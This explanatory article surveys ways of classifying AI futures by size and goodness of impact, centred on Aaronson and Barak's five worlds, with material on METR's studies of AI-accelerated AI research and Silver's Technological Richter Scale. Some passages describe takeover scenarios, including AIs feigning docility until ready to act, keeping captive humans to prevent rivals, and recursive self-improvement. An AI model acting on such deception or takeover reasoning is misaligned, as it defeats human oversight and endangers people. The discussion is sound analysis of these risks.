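# Classifying AI futures by how large the impact is and whether it is good or bad

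## What scenarios are, and the two questions used to sort them

Researchers, survey designers and governments who want to think ahead about artificial intelligence (AI) usually divide its possible futures into a small number of classes. They mostly do this by asking how much AI changes the world (magnitude) and whether the change is good or bad (valence). Many schemes combine the two questions, including the "five worlds" of the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak.

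The practice is older than the current interest in AI. Futures studies is the academic field that examines how people think about the future. In that field, Börjeson and colleagues compared nine existing schemes for classifying work on the future in *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) and found no consensus among them. They still thought such schemes were useful, because researchers who lack a common language find it hard to compare or improve their methods.

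Describing a class of AI futures requires stating assumptions that a phrase like "AI will change everything" leaves out, such as how capable the systems become and how quickly firms adopt them. Forecasters can then estimate the probability of that class, and a government can ask which of its policies would suit those futures and which would be useless or harmful.

Disagreement about how large AI's impact will be has already led to disputes over AI law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recalls that he and others expected AI to reshape policy as thoroughly as the industrial revolution did. People who looked only at the products of the day saw something closer to a consumer app or a cryptocurrency. By his account, most policymakers therefore preferred to leave the companies alone, and Anthropic and other advocates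 of safety rules asked for modest measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. This is one side's account of the other side's beliefs.

Sorting can also be too crude. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, uses the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" to describe how attention slides towards the utopian and dystopian extremes. He wants more work on the large space in between.

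### Scenarios, forecasts and conditional forecasts

A scenario describes one way the future could go, without claiming that it is the most likely way. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) recruited 52 news consumers, 52 content creators and 52 technology developers in the European Union to write scenarios. They asked each participant for a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, in which generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) damages the news. The story needed a setting, characters and a plot, and it had to be both believable and inventive. The published analysis covers 119 people. Because the instructions asked only for harms, the negative stories are not evidence that a negative future is likely.

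A forecast gives the probability of an outcome or predicts the value of a quantity. *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Costa and Aparicio, 2025) cites an earlier study's forecast of a high probability that unemployment due to AI will reach 40 to 50 percent by 2040. The outcome and date are definite enough to check, but the probability is not, because a forecaster who says "high" can later claim to have meant 60 percent or 95 percent.

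A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a stated scenario comes about. For example, AI developers rely on "scaling laws", regularities that link a model's abilities to the computing power behind it. In his June essay, Amodei writes that if these continue for another year or two, the world will probably get what he calls powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A reader can accept that claim and still think the scaling laws are about to fail.

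Conditional forecasts matter because they are the step from a set of scenarios to an overall forecast. If the scenarios S₁, S₂ and so on do not overlap, and together cover every possibility, then the probability of an outcome X is

P(X) = P(X | S₁) × P(S₁) + P(X | S₂) × P(S₂) + …

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress has a 60 percent chance of being slow and a 40 percent chance of being fast. She gives a severe rise in unemployment a 10 percent chance if progress is slow and a 50 percent chance if it is fast. Her overall probability of a severe rise is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 26 percent. This calculation is valid only if the classes don't overlap and together cover every possibility, and scenarios written as stories rarely meet both conditions. Many of the stories in the news study, for example, could come true together.

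People often treat scenarios as forecasts. One example is *AI 2027*, a story from the AI Futures Project in which AI systems soon surpass human abilities. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, counts it among the influential forecasts of AI progress and faults it for overestimating the length of the tasks AI can complete in real research work. Reading it as a forecast is understandable, since the title contains a year. But a scenario that misses its dates, unlike a forecast, could still be right about what happens later.

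### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

The standard division of scenarios comes from Börjeson and colleagues, who sorted them by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, and explorative scenarios address what can happen. Normative scenarios start from a target and show how to reach it. The scheme derives from an older split between probable, possible and preferable futures.

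*Scenario methods*, a set of notes by the arts and research network FoAM, lists two sub-types of each kind. Predictive scenarios include forecasts and "what if" studies, which are close to conditional forecasts of what would follow if a certain law passed or a certain model appeared. Explorative scenarios may be external, about forces the user cannot control, or strategic, about the consequences of the user's own choices. For a small country, a scenario about the pace of AI research in California is external, and one about its own school curriculum is strategic. Normative scenarios are preserving if the target can be reached by adjusting present arrangements, and transforming if those arrangements block it.

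Börjeson and colleagues deliberately use the word "scenario" to include forecasts, and they admit that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn would have objected. *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), a guide from PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, uses the word more narrowly, for possible and desirable futures and the developments that lead to them, but not for probable futures. The narrower sense is more useful for AI, where it is important to keep a vivid description of a future separate from a claim about how likely it is.

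Typologies of AI futures are usually explorative, meaning they lay out what could happen so that people can compare cases. Kieslich and colleagues consider explorative scenarios the best fit for assessing AI's impact. But the same typology can serve other purposes. When a survey designer asks experts for the probability of each class, the typology is used to make a prediction. It becomes normative when an author names one class "the good future" and explains how to get there.

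### Magnitude and valence

Magnitude is how much AI changes the world, for better or worse. Valence is whether the change is good or bad, by a stated standard and for a stated group of people. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other.

People can agree on the magnitude of AI's impact but disagree on its valence, meaning whether it is good or bad. For example, two people might both think AI will matter about as much as electricity did, but one expects cheaper medicine and shorter working hours while the other expects mass surveillance and a collapse in workers' bargaining power. People who agree that AI is good can also disagree on how much it matters. One might value it at $50 a year to the average person, as a better search engine and spelling checker, while another expects it to be worth $50,000 a year. Both would be "optimists" in a poll whose only question was whether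 AI is good or bad, though they would probably want quite different laws.

A judgment of valence has to specify a standard and the people it covers, because gains and losses can cancel. Suppose AI makes half of a country richer by 10 units a head and the other half poorer by 10. The average change is zero, so the valence is neutral by a standard that looks only at averages. Someone who gives extra weight to the losses of the poor might call the outcome bad. The size of the change, ignoring its direction, is still 10 units a head, so a net effect near zero is no evidence that the magnitude is small.

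Scenario labels that combine the size of AI's impact with whether it is good or bad hide the distinction between the two. Costa and Aparicio describe an optimistic future, technological stagnation, a focus on sustainability and an economic downturn. The optimistic future assumes both rapid progress and good results, while stagnation assumes little progress. No scenario pairs rapid progress with bad results, although the equations in the same paper allow for one. Social well-being in their model depends on a term δA, where A is the level of AI and digital education. The size of δ determines how strongly AI affects well-being, and its sign determines whether AI helps or hurts. Economic growth has a separate coefficient, so AI could raise growth while lowering well-being, an outcome that the four scenario names don't suggest.

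Surveys have also sometimes left out the size of the impact. According to Avin, surveys of AI experts have mainly covered when certain capabilities will arrive and whether their impact will be positive or negative. He also cautions that such surveys record what people believe, and that the estimates could all be wrong in the same way.

A person can think the magnitude of AI's impact will be very large while its valence could still go either way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, but he also counts loss of control, bioterrorism and economic disruption among its serious risks. In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the people who build and govern it can change the odds. If he is right, forecasting valence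 partly means forecasting what people will decide to do.

Amodei and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, agree on magnitude, since both expect AI systems of enormous power, but they disagree on policy. Amodei wants to slow the work down, with a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar wants to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. They differ on whether anyone can make such systems safe. Amodei also says that a ban is infeasible and might let authoritarian states build such systems first, an objection that neither magnitude nor valence captures.

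### AGI, HLMI and transformative AI

Three terms for advanced AI recur in these classifications. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can match or beat people at essentially any cognitive task. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, is AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, though earlier surveys defined it differently. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, though writers set that threshold differently.

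AGI and HLMI describe what a system can do, and HLMI adds a condition on cost. Transformative AI describes how much AI changes the world. An AGI might not be transformative if a government forbade firms to use it, and narrower systems might transform an economy without any of them being general. None of the three terms implies that the result is good.

AGI is also hard to define. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. Entrepreneur's opinion article *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* points out that OpenAI itself made no such claim and that there is no agreed test for AGI. Press definitions vary too, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) defines AGI simply as a system that outperforms humans at most tasks.

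### Where AI stood in late 2026

The development that mattered most for magnitude was the use of AI to build AI. Its endpoint is recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how close Anthropic had come to this. According to the Indian Express, the main result was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and attributed most of it to AI.

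There are several reasons to treat that number with caution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). People were also still in charge, and in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

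In a second METR study, from 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete, which had been doubling about every four months. The new study added tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

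The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the Anthropic result as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam looked at data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI and found progress far behind the same timeline, with the gap widening between June and October. They disagree partly because they relied on different companies and different kinds of work. Naam used little Anthropic data because Anthropic had not released any in comparable detail. They could both be right if AI improves quickly on work that a machine can check and slowly on work that it cannot. In that case, the size of the impact depends on how much of the economy is work that a machine can check.

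TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released between 9 and 18 November. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests per active business user to its most advanced reasoning models grew 3.5 times from April to November, while requests of all kinds grew 1.4 times. These figures come from the company selling the models, and they measure use, which can grow a lot without firms producing more.

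On the side of harm, hacking by autonomous AI agents earlier in the year had led Amodei to call for a slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Huang and President Trump did not. Then on 2 December three US security bodies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptographic systems now used to keep information such as messages and payments private. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat", though the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. Outside experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still switch to the new algorithms quickly.

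## The five worlds of Aaronson and Barak

*Five Worlds of AI*, an April 2023 blog post by Aaronson and Barak, is the simplest typology that uses both the size of AI's impact and whether it is good or bad. Aaronson and Barak wanted people arguing about AI risk to state their assumptions. They described five extreme futures without saying how likely each one was, though traders on Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* have since bet on them.

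Up to three questions determine which of the five worlds a future belongs to. The first is whether AI progress fizzles out. If it does, the future is AI-Fizzle. If it doesn't, the second question is whether civilisation continues in a form that people today would recognise, and the third is whether the result is good. When civilisation recognisably continues, the good outcome is Futurama and the bad one is AI-Dystopia. When it doesn't, the good outcome is Singularia and the bad one is Paperclipalypse. The first two questions separate three sizes of impact, and the third concerns the valence of that impact.

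### What each world assumes

In AI-Fizzle, AI progress stalls fairly soon. AI still matters more than cryptocurrency did, taking over some jobs and raising productivity, but it disappoints people who expected a new industrial revolution. Aaronson and Barak compare it to nuclear power, which thrilled people at first but decades later has mostly not lived up to its promise. Politics could hold AI back, as many would say it held back nuclear power. Or the cost of data and computation could rise so steeply with performance and reliability that people remain cheaper and more dependable for most jobs.

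In Futurama, AI matters about as much as the scientific, industrial or information revolutions. AI systems do many of the tasks of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, and in some fields they do better than any person. The scenario assumes that they remain tools. Almost nobody thinks they are sentient, and people get used to them as they got used to losing to computers at chess. Most of the harm comes from careless or malicious humans, and on balance AI reduces poverty and widens access to food, health care and education.

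AI-Dystopia has nearly the same technology as Futurama, but differs in who controls it and what they do with it. Governments and companies use it to watch people on a much larger scale, and it destroys huge numbers of jobs while making a tiny elite rich. It also removes an old check on oppression, because a ruler who relies on machines doesn't have to worry about people refusing or quietly sabotaging orders.

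Singularia requires a technical break from the pattern so far, in which stronger AI has needed ever more data and computing power. In Singularia, AI no longer depends on people for data, hardware or energy, and it improves itself at a growing pace by doing its own science. The AIs pursue goals in the physical world and are roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond *Homo erectus*. They are kind, either because someone designed them carefully or as a by-product of their human origins, and they give everyone material abundance.

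Paperclipalypse assumes the same kind of AI, but hostile or indifferent to humans, and humanity dies out as the Neanderthals did. The name comes from a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which has no use for people. In the usual telling, extinction comes very fast, and the AIs pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to act. Paperclipalypse could therefore look exactly like Futurama for a while, with AIs that seem just as useful and obedient.

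Matt, a reader of the post, used the tree to explain why people who worry about AI often can't agree on anything. One camp argues over whether AI will lead to Futurama or AI-Dystopia, and the other over whether it will lead to Singularia or Paperclipalypse. Each camp takes for granted how large AI's impact will be, and neither expects AI to fizzle.

### The model: Impagliazzo's worlds

The number five and the whimsical names come from Russell Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), which describes five possible worlds. Which one we live in depends on whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science, and on some related questions. Roughly, P equals NP if a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Impagliazzo illustrated the worlds with Professor Grouse, the teacher who told the young Gauss's class to add up the numbers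 from 1 to 100. In Impagliazzo's version, Grouse becomes obsessed with humiliating Gauss by setting a problem that Grouse can solve and Gauss can't.

- **Algorithmica.** P equals NP, or near enough. Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse is able to check.
- **Heuristica.** Hard problems exist, but it is hard to find them. Grouse might need a week to come up with a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day.
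- **Pessiland.** Hard problems are easy to find, but nobody can produce one together with its answer. Grouse can stump Gauss, but he can't solve the problem either.
- **Minicrypt.** Grouse can produce a hard problem along with its answer. This takes a "one-way function", a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse.
- **Cryptomania.** Grouse and a favourite pupil can agree on such a problem by talking in front of the class, and Gauss, who hears every word, still can't solve it. This is public-key cryptography.

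Public-key cryptography requires one-way functions, which require problems that are hard on average, which in turn require that P does not equal NP. Because each of these four claims requires the next, only five of the sixteen combinations of true and false are possible, and these are the five mutually exclusive worlds. A course at MIT accordingly taught that we live in exactly one of them and don't know which. Impagliazzo was a little more careful, calling his claim to have covered every possibility informal. He also set aside the case of an algorithm that is fast for some sizes of problem and slow for others. Such an algorithm could move us between worlds as technology advanced.

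Aaronson and Barak point out that their worlds differ from mathematical conjectures, which are already true or false even if nobody knows which. The effect of AI will depend partly on mathematics but also on discoveries, laws and social choices, so the future could be a mixture of the five worlds, something outside them, or a move from one to another. Combining conditional forecasts into an overall one requires classes that do not overlap, so it is risky to use the five worlds for this. For example, if someone gives Futurama a 40 percent chance and Singularia 30 percent, it is unclear how she counts a century in which one follows the other.

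Impagliazzo says what a researcher would have to prove to show that we live in each of his worlds, but Aaronson and Barak offer no such tests for theirs. Finding an efficient algorithm for one of the hardest problems in NP, for example, would be enough to establish Impagliazzo's Algorithmica. When a reader asked which of the five worlds 2023 belonged to, Aaronson replied that the categories describe the difference between the present and a hypothetical future, so the present is by definition closest to AI-Fizzle. He added that someone who cared more about the rate of progress might say Futurama or AI-Dystopia, depending on their politics. Barak suggested using changes in GDP to tell the three levels of magnitude apart, but neither he nor Aaronson set thresholds.

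Without a date, even AI-Fizzle is ambiguous. In the original post, AI progress stalls fairly soon, but on the forum LessWrong the term now covers futures in which nobody ever creates transformative AI. A future in which progress stalled until 2110 and then took off would fit the original description but not the later one. Another reader of the post, Jonathan, argued that the three levels are phases, which humanity will pass through at an unknown speed unless it decides to stop or hits a fundamental obstacle. If he is right, AI-Fizzle and Futurama are periods of waiting, and the choice between Singularia and Paperclipalypse matters far more than anything else in the tree.

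### What regulation should do in each world

Aaronson and Barak think that the right rules for AI depend heavily on which world one expects. They consider regulation not very important in AI-Fizzle. In Futurama, its main purpose is to keep the world from becoming AI-Dystopia, which calls for antitrust law and open science so that a few companies or governments don't gain all the power. Developers might have to run trials before mass deployment, as drug makers do, and might delay some releases. But most of the effort against criminals and hostile states would go into defence, such as using AI to protect computers from AI-aided hackers. They compare this approach to cryptography policy, since most academic experts think cryptography should stay available to ordinary citizens even though criminals use it too.

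Aaronson and Barak think regulation would be unnecessary in Singularia, except perhaps to speed AI up, while in Paperclipalypse they think only the most draconian measures could work.

The advice on AI-Fizzle is doubtful even if AI does fizzle. Nuclear power, Aaronson and Barak's example of a technology that fizzled, is among the most heavily regulated industries in the world, because a technology can disappoint its investors and still be dangerous. A commenter named Tyson similarly argued that AI was already strong enough in 2023 to do serious damage and that nobody could prove that a fizzle was permanent. The hacking by autonomous agents in 2026 strengthens this argument, since those agents would still exist if all progress stopped now.

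The advice on Singularia is useful only to someone who already knows that the AIs will be kind. Singularia and Paperclipalypse share the same technical assumptions, and Aaronson and Barak leave open whether the AIs' kindness comes from careful design or luck. If it comes from careful design, rules requiring such design would get us to Singularia, so they are not superfluous.

Rules that suit one world may also do harm in another. A commenter called Jisk objected that antitrust law and open science would be catastrophic if superintelligence were on its way, because they would guarantee a race among many closely matched developers, each hurrying past new levels of capability with minimal safety checks. Aaronson agreed that different expectations could justify opposite policies, with more openness as the remedy for AI-Dystopia and less for Paperclipalypse. Since experts disagreed about which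 world was coming, he wanted governments to regulate AI slowly and cautiously. However, slow regulation is also a policy choice, suited to a world in which AI develops slowly.

### Does the argument for setting Paperclipalypse aside work?

Aaronson and Barak give a reason to pay less attention to Paperclipalypse that does not depend on how likely it is. They argue that if almost anyone with a few billion dollars will soon be able to build a self-improving AI that might destroy the world, only a worldwide ban enforced by armies could prevent disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls for such a ban. Ordinary rules would delay the disaster by a few years at most. They conclude that one might therefore want to focus on the other worlds "for methodological reasons alone".

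The underlying principle is sensible. The value of working on a world is roughly its probability multiplied by the difference the work would make there, so if the work would make no difference, the probability is irrelevant. But this justifies setting Paperclipalypse aside only if ordinary rules make almost no difference to it, which is much less clear.

A delay of a few years is worth a lot. A commenter named Bruno compared it to telling a terminally ill patient that she has a few more years to live. For eight billion people, three years comes to 24 billion years of life, including whole childhoods.

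A delay could also change the outcome. Someone might think there is a 10 percent chance of self-improving AI, and that if it comes, a few extra years of safety research would lower the chance of extinction from 50 percent to 48 percent. On those estimates, the delay would reduce the overall risk of extinction by 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 percentage points. That would save 16 million lives in expectation, even though the rule would almost always make no difference. One might distrust calculations that give so much weight to tiny changes in probability, but that is a different objection from saying that the rule does nothing.

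The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that almost anyone with the money could soon build such a system. If only a few companies could, which seems closer to the situation in late 2026, ordinary tools like licences, inspections or the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei has suggested could have some effect on them. Rules written for Futurama could also make Paperclipalypse more likely, as Jisk points out. A government would need to think about Paperclipalypse to avoid that mistake, even if it could not prevent the disaster outright. So the argument is good for the fastest and cheapest version of Paperclipalypse but weak for the others.

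### Where the classes fit badly

A reader called Malcolm S found a gap in the tree by plotting the five worlds on a graph, with the amount of change (0 to 2) on one axis and valence (−2 to +2) on the other. AI-Fizzle is at (0, 0), Futurama at (1, +1), AI-Dystopia at (1, −1), Singularia at (2, +2) and Paperclipalypse at (2, −2). No world is at (2, 0), where civilisation changes beyond recognition in a way that is partly good and partly bad. Malcolm S thought the economist Robin Hanson would put most of the probability there. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a society of computer copies of human minds, which is neither a utopia nor an extinction.

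Aaronson replied that the post allows mixed verdicts, since it says that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. But as Malcolm S answered, that remark concerns only the middle level of magnitude. The post doesn't cover mixed verdicts on much larger changes. On his graph, the size of the valence always equals the amount of change, so the tree builds in the assumption that the biggest changes are either wonderful or terrible. Aaronson and Barak don't argue for this assumption.

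The extreme examples also make the classes look further apart than they are. Daniel Paleka argued that Aaronson and Barak grouped futures by outcome and then picked one typical future to stand for each group. The examples they picked are far apart, but two nearly identical histories that differ by a single person's decision could end in different groups. Aaronson described the worlds as points on a continuum, on which a sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively Singularia and a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia is effectively Paperclipalypse.

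Grouping by outcome also puts very different causes together. Ilya Zakharevich described a superintelligence that is street-smart but not wise, and that destroys itself and everyone else through a stupid mistake, perhaps because it doesn't plan far enough ahead. Aaronson called this a variant of Paperclipalypse. Zakharevich answered that it calls for different precautions, because controlling a machine that kills us in pursuit of its goals is a different problem from controlling one that blunders. AI-Dystopia also combines different causes. One reader split it into a chaotic version, in which fake news and deepfakes destroy trust in institutions, and an authoritarian version, in which governments use AI to watch and censor their citizens. He noted that fear of the first could become the pretext for the second. A policy against "AI-Dystopia" in general could therefore push a country from one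 kind into the other.

The classification shows why a supporter of open science and a supporter of secrecy might both be reasoning well from different expectations, so Paleka's conclusion that it offers nothing to act on goes too far. The classification helps much less in choosing a particular safeguard, which requires knowing how things would go wrong.

Whether a future is good or bad also depends on whose interests count. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs would go, Aaronson said it could belong to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one thought life as a cyborg was heaven, hell or neither. Isaac Grosof objected that Singularia and Paperclipalypse differ only in how the AIs treat humans. He would count any future full of beings with interesting and joyful lives, human or not, as Singularia, and keep Paperclipalypse for futures where no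 such lives are ever lived again. By his standard, humanity's extinction could lead to Singularia. Most people would find that hard to accept, but the tree doesn't rule it out, because it doesn't specify for whom the result has to be good.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Barak's answer

Aaronson and Barak say that the canonical version of Paperclipalypse involves an AI with a "strong but weirdly-specific goal". Yudkowsky replied that the danger doesn't require such a goal. Training might produce a mind with thousands of desires, nine-tenths of which might be easy to satisfy, while the rest could only be satisfied by using up the nearby galaxies. The danger, in his view, is that the best future by that mind's standards doesn't happen to include thriving humans. He compared dismissing the paperclip story as far-fetched to sitting in a burning house and taking comfort in how unlikely the fire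 is to come from one exact direction.

Barak answered that the single goal in the post is a typical depiction, not a requirement. He also thought that having a thousand strong goals was much the same as having one. His main disagreement was about how strong AIs' goals would be. He wrote that humans have no goal for which they would use up all the Earth's resources, and that they have become more careful about preserving other species. He guessed at two reasons why AIs might be different and rejected both.

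The first is that training works by optimisation, which might produce single-minded systems. Barak pointed out that language models trained to predict the next word gain many other abilities as well, so training for one target can produce a mind that does many things. But a system with many abilities might still want something terrible.

The second is that a superintelligence could foresee the future so well that it had no need to keep humans in reserve. Barak thought the future too uncertain for that, so any AI that wanted to survive would have to be cautious, like a university managing an endowment that must last for centuries. The best reply came from a commenter named Paul, who pointed out that an AI could keep humans in reserve with a small zoo or a bank of human DNA. It would have no reason to leave humans free, since free humans might build a rival. So even if Barak is right about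 caution, his argument gives an AI a reason to preserve the human species but not human civilisation. A future with a few captive humans is also hard to place in the tree, because it is neither Singularia nor extinction.

The deeper disagreement is over what kinds of minds people might create. Another commenter, lewikee, argued that without a lot of work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), nearly all futures with self-improving AI would end in Paperclipalypse. Aaronson replied that this follows if a superintelligence is like a random draw from all possible minds, but that the AIs humans are likely to build will be very far from random. He concluded only that nobody knows whether things will go well. He added that smarter systems better understand what people want from them, but that their failures do more damage.

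### What the authors have said since

In 2023 Aaronson kept AI-Fizzle on the list although some of his friends thought it too unlikely to include. He could imagine AI running short of training data and never getting past mixing and matching ideas already on the internet. By September 2026 he had changed his mind. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he writes that the Singularity seems to have started already, though very unevenly distributed, and that there is no real uncertainty left that the rest of our lives will mostly revolve around AI. His main evidence comes from mathematics. An OpenAI model had produced a 166-page solution to a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by building on an approach human mathematicians had pioneered. AI was also helping to settle other long-standing problems almost daily.

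This is strong evidence against the limit Aaronson had in mind in 2023, but weaker evidence against the other routes to AI-Fizzle. Computers can check mathematical proofs but not most other work, and OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing for the Navier-Stokes solution, so AI could still prove too expensive or unreliable for many ordinary jobs. A ban like the one Representative Casar wants could also hold it back. Aaronson now says that Yudkowsky was right about what the greatest challenge of our lifetimes would be. That concession is about the size of AI's impact, and Aaronson still sees enormous uncertainty about what the future will look like.

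Barak, who now works on alignment at OpenAI and teaches at Harvard, has stayed closer to the 2023 advice for Futurama. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he worries about safety measures that reduce competition among AI companies or reserve advanced AI for a favoured few. He wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks, and OpenAI would have to obey any broader ones.

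Aaronson and Barak may also no longer agree that Singularia is good. Barak writes that a future controlled by AI, or by a small group of unelected people, would not be a good one even if everyone were materially well off. That seems to rule out a world run by benevolent machines. Aaronson described much the same world to MIT students in *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, with a single super-AI that provides for everyone and stops people from harming each other or building a dangerous rival. He admitted that something would be lost if nobody needed humans to build or defend civilisation or make scientific discoveries. But he said most people already find meaning in things such as family, community and food, and that given the realistic alternatives he would accept such a future "in a heartbeat".

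## How to measure the size of AI's impact

Aaronson and Barak describe five worlds that differ in how much AI changes the world, but they set no thresholds between one size of change and the next. Other writers have tried to distinguish sizes of change in three ways. Some compare AI with past technologies, some name a threshold that AI would have to cross, and some choose a measurable quantity, such as economic growth. These methods can rank the same technology very differently.

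### The Technological Richter Scale

The election forecaster Nate Silver introduced the Technological Richter Scale (TRS) in his book *On the Edge* (2024). It rates inventions from 1, a half-formed thought in the shower, to 10. A level 5 invention matters within its own category, like the leading brand of windscreen wipers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes Silver's account of the higher levels:

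- **Level 6** is for candidates for technology of the year, which disrupt their own field and have some effects beyond it. Post-it notes are a 6.0. The video recorder is close to 7, because it also changed the film industry.
- **Level 7** is for the leading inventions of a decade, which measurably affect everyday life. Silver puts credit cards near the bottom of this level and social media near the top.
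- **Level 8** is for candidates for technology of the century, which disrupt the whole of society. His examples are cars, electricity and the internet.
- **Level 9** is for inventions that permanently changed the course of history, such as fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press. Silver adds nuclear weapons, though he calls them an odd case.
- **Level 10** is for a technology that opens a new epoch for the planet as well as for humanity. AI taking over from humans as the dominant power on Earth would qualify, and so would other kinds of "technological singularity".

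Silver also drew a chart of how good or bad AI's effects might be at each level, but the levels themselves are about magnitude.

Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale (TRS) is modeled on the earthquake scale. Each level is ten times as powerful as the one below, and higher levels are rarer, as big earthquakes are. Even for earthquakes, the size of a step depends on what is measured. One step up the Richter scale means ten times as much shaking but about 32 times as much energy.

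The claim about rarity is partly true by definition, because there is one technology of the century for every ten technologies of the decade. But a technology's rarity doesn't show how large its impact is. The best sprinter of the century is not ten times as fast as the best sprinter of the decade, and the best invention of the century might likewise be only twice as important as the best of the decade.

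Testing the claim that each level is ten times larger than the last requires a common unit, such as dollars. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by Anthropic's Claude that microwave ovens, which Silver puts at level 6, have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time. He thinks their full value is several times higher. If $4.5 trillion is typical of level 6, then a level 8 technology is worth $450 trillion, or about four years of world output at today's rate. That isn't an absurd figure for electricity, which is at level 8. A level 9 technology, such as fire, would be worth about forty years of output. It is hard to see how anyone could check that figure for fire, since nearly every later invention depends on it.

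Mowshowitz finds the scale useful but disputes some of the placings. He thinks credit cards could be an 8. He objects most to Silver's placing blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s. When he polled people online, blockchain lost heavily to a series of level 6 inventions, and he moved it down to a low 6 at best. Microwaves then lost to the real 7s, and electricity easily beat the internet and cars, though Silver puts all three at the same level. Comparing inventions in pairs is a sensible method, because it is easier to say which of two inventions matters more than to give either a number, but people who answer one newsletter writer's polls are not a fair sample.

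The scale also shows that people use the word "fizzle" differently. Mowshowitz counts AI as a fizzle if it turns out to be "only internet big", which is level 8. Aaronson and Barak put a change as large as the information revolution in the class above AI-Fizzle, with Futurama and AI-Dystopia. So two people who each give AI-Fizzle a 30 percent chance might disagree about how much AI is likely to matter.

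### Thresholds for transformative AI

A threshold avoids the need for a full ranking. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a term for the kind of AI that mattered most to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where he worked. His rough definition of transformative AI was the familiar one, a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

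- It can do all the work of human scientists, without help, in developing some other technology that people come to see as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at about the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

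Of the three tests, only the one about jobs and wages adds precision, since the other two repeat the comparison they are supposed to clarify. It is also the only one that AI could pass without changing anything, if laws or customers kept it out of the work. Karnofsky accepts that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thinks AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. Neither definition requires general abilities, since a system that excelled only at designing experiments might speed up science enough to qualify.

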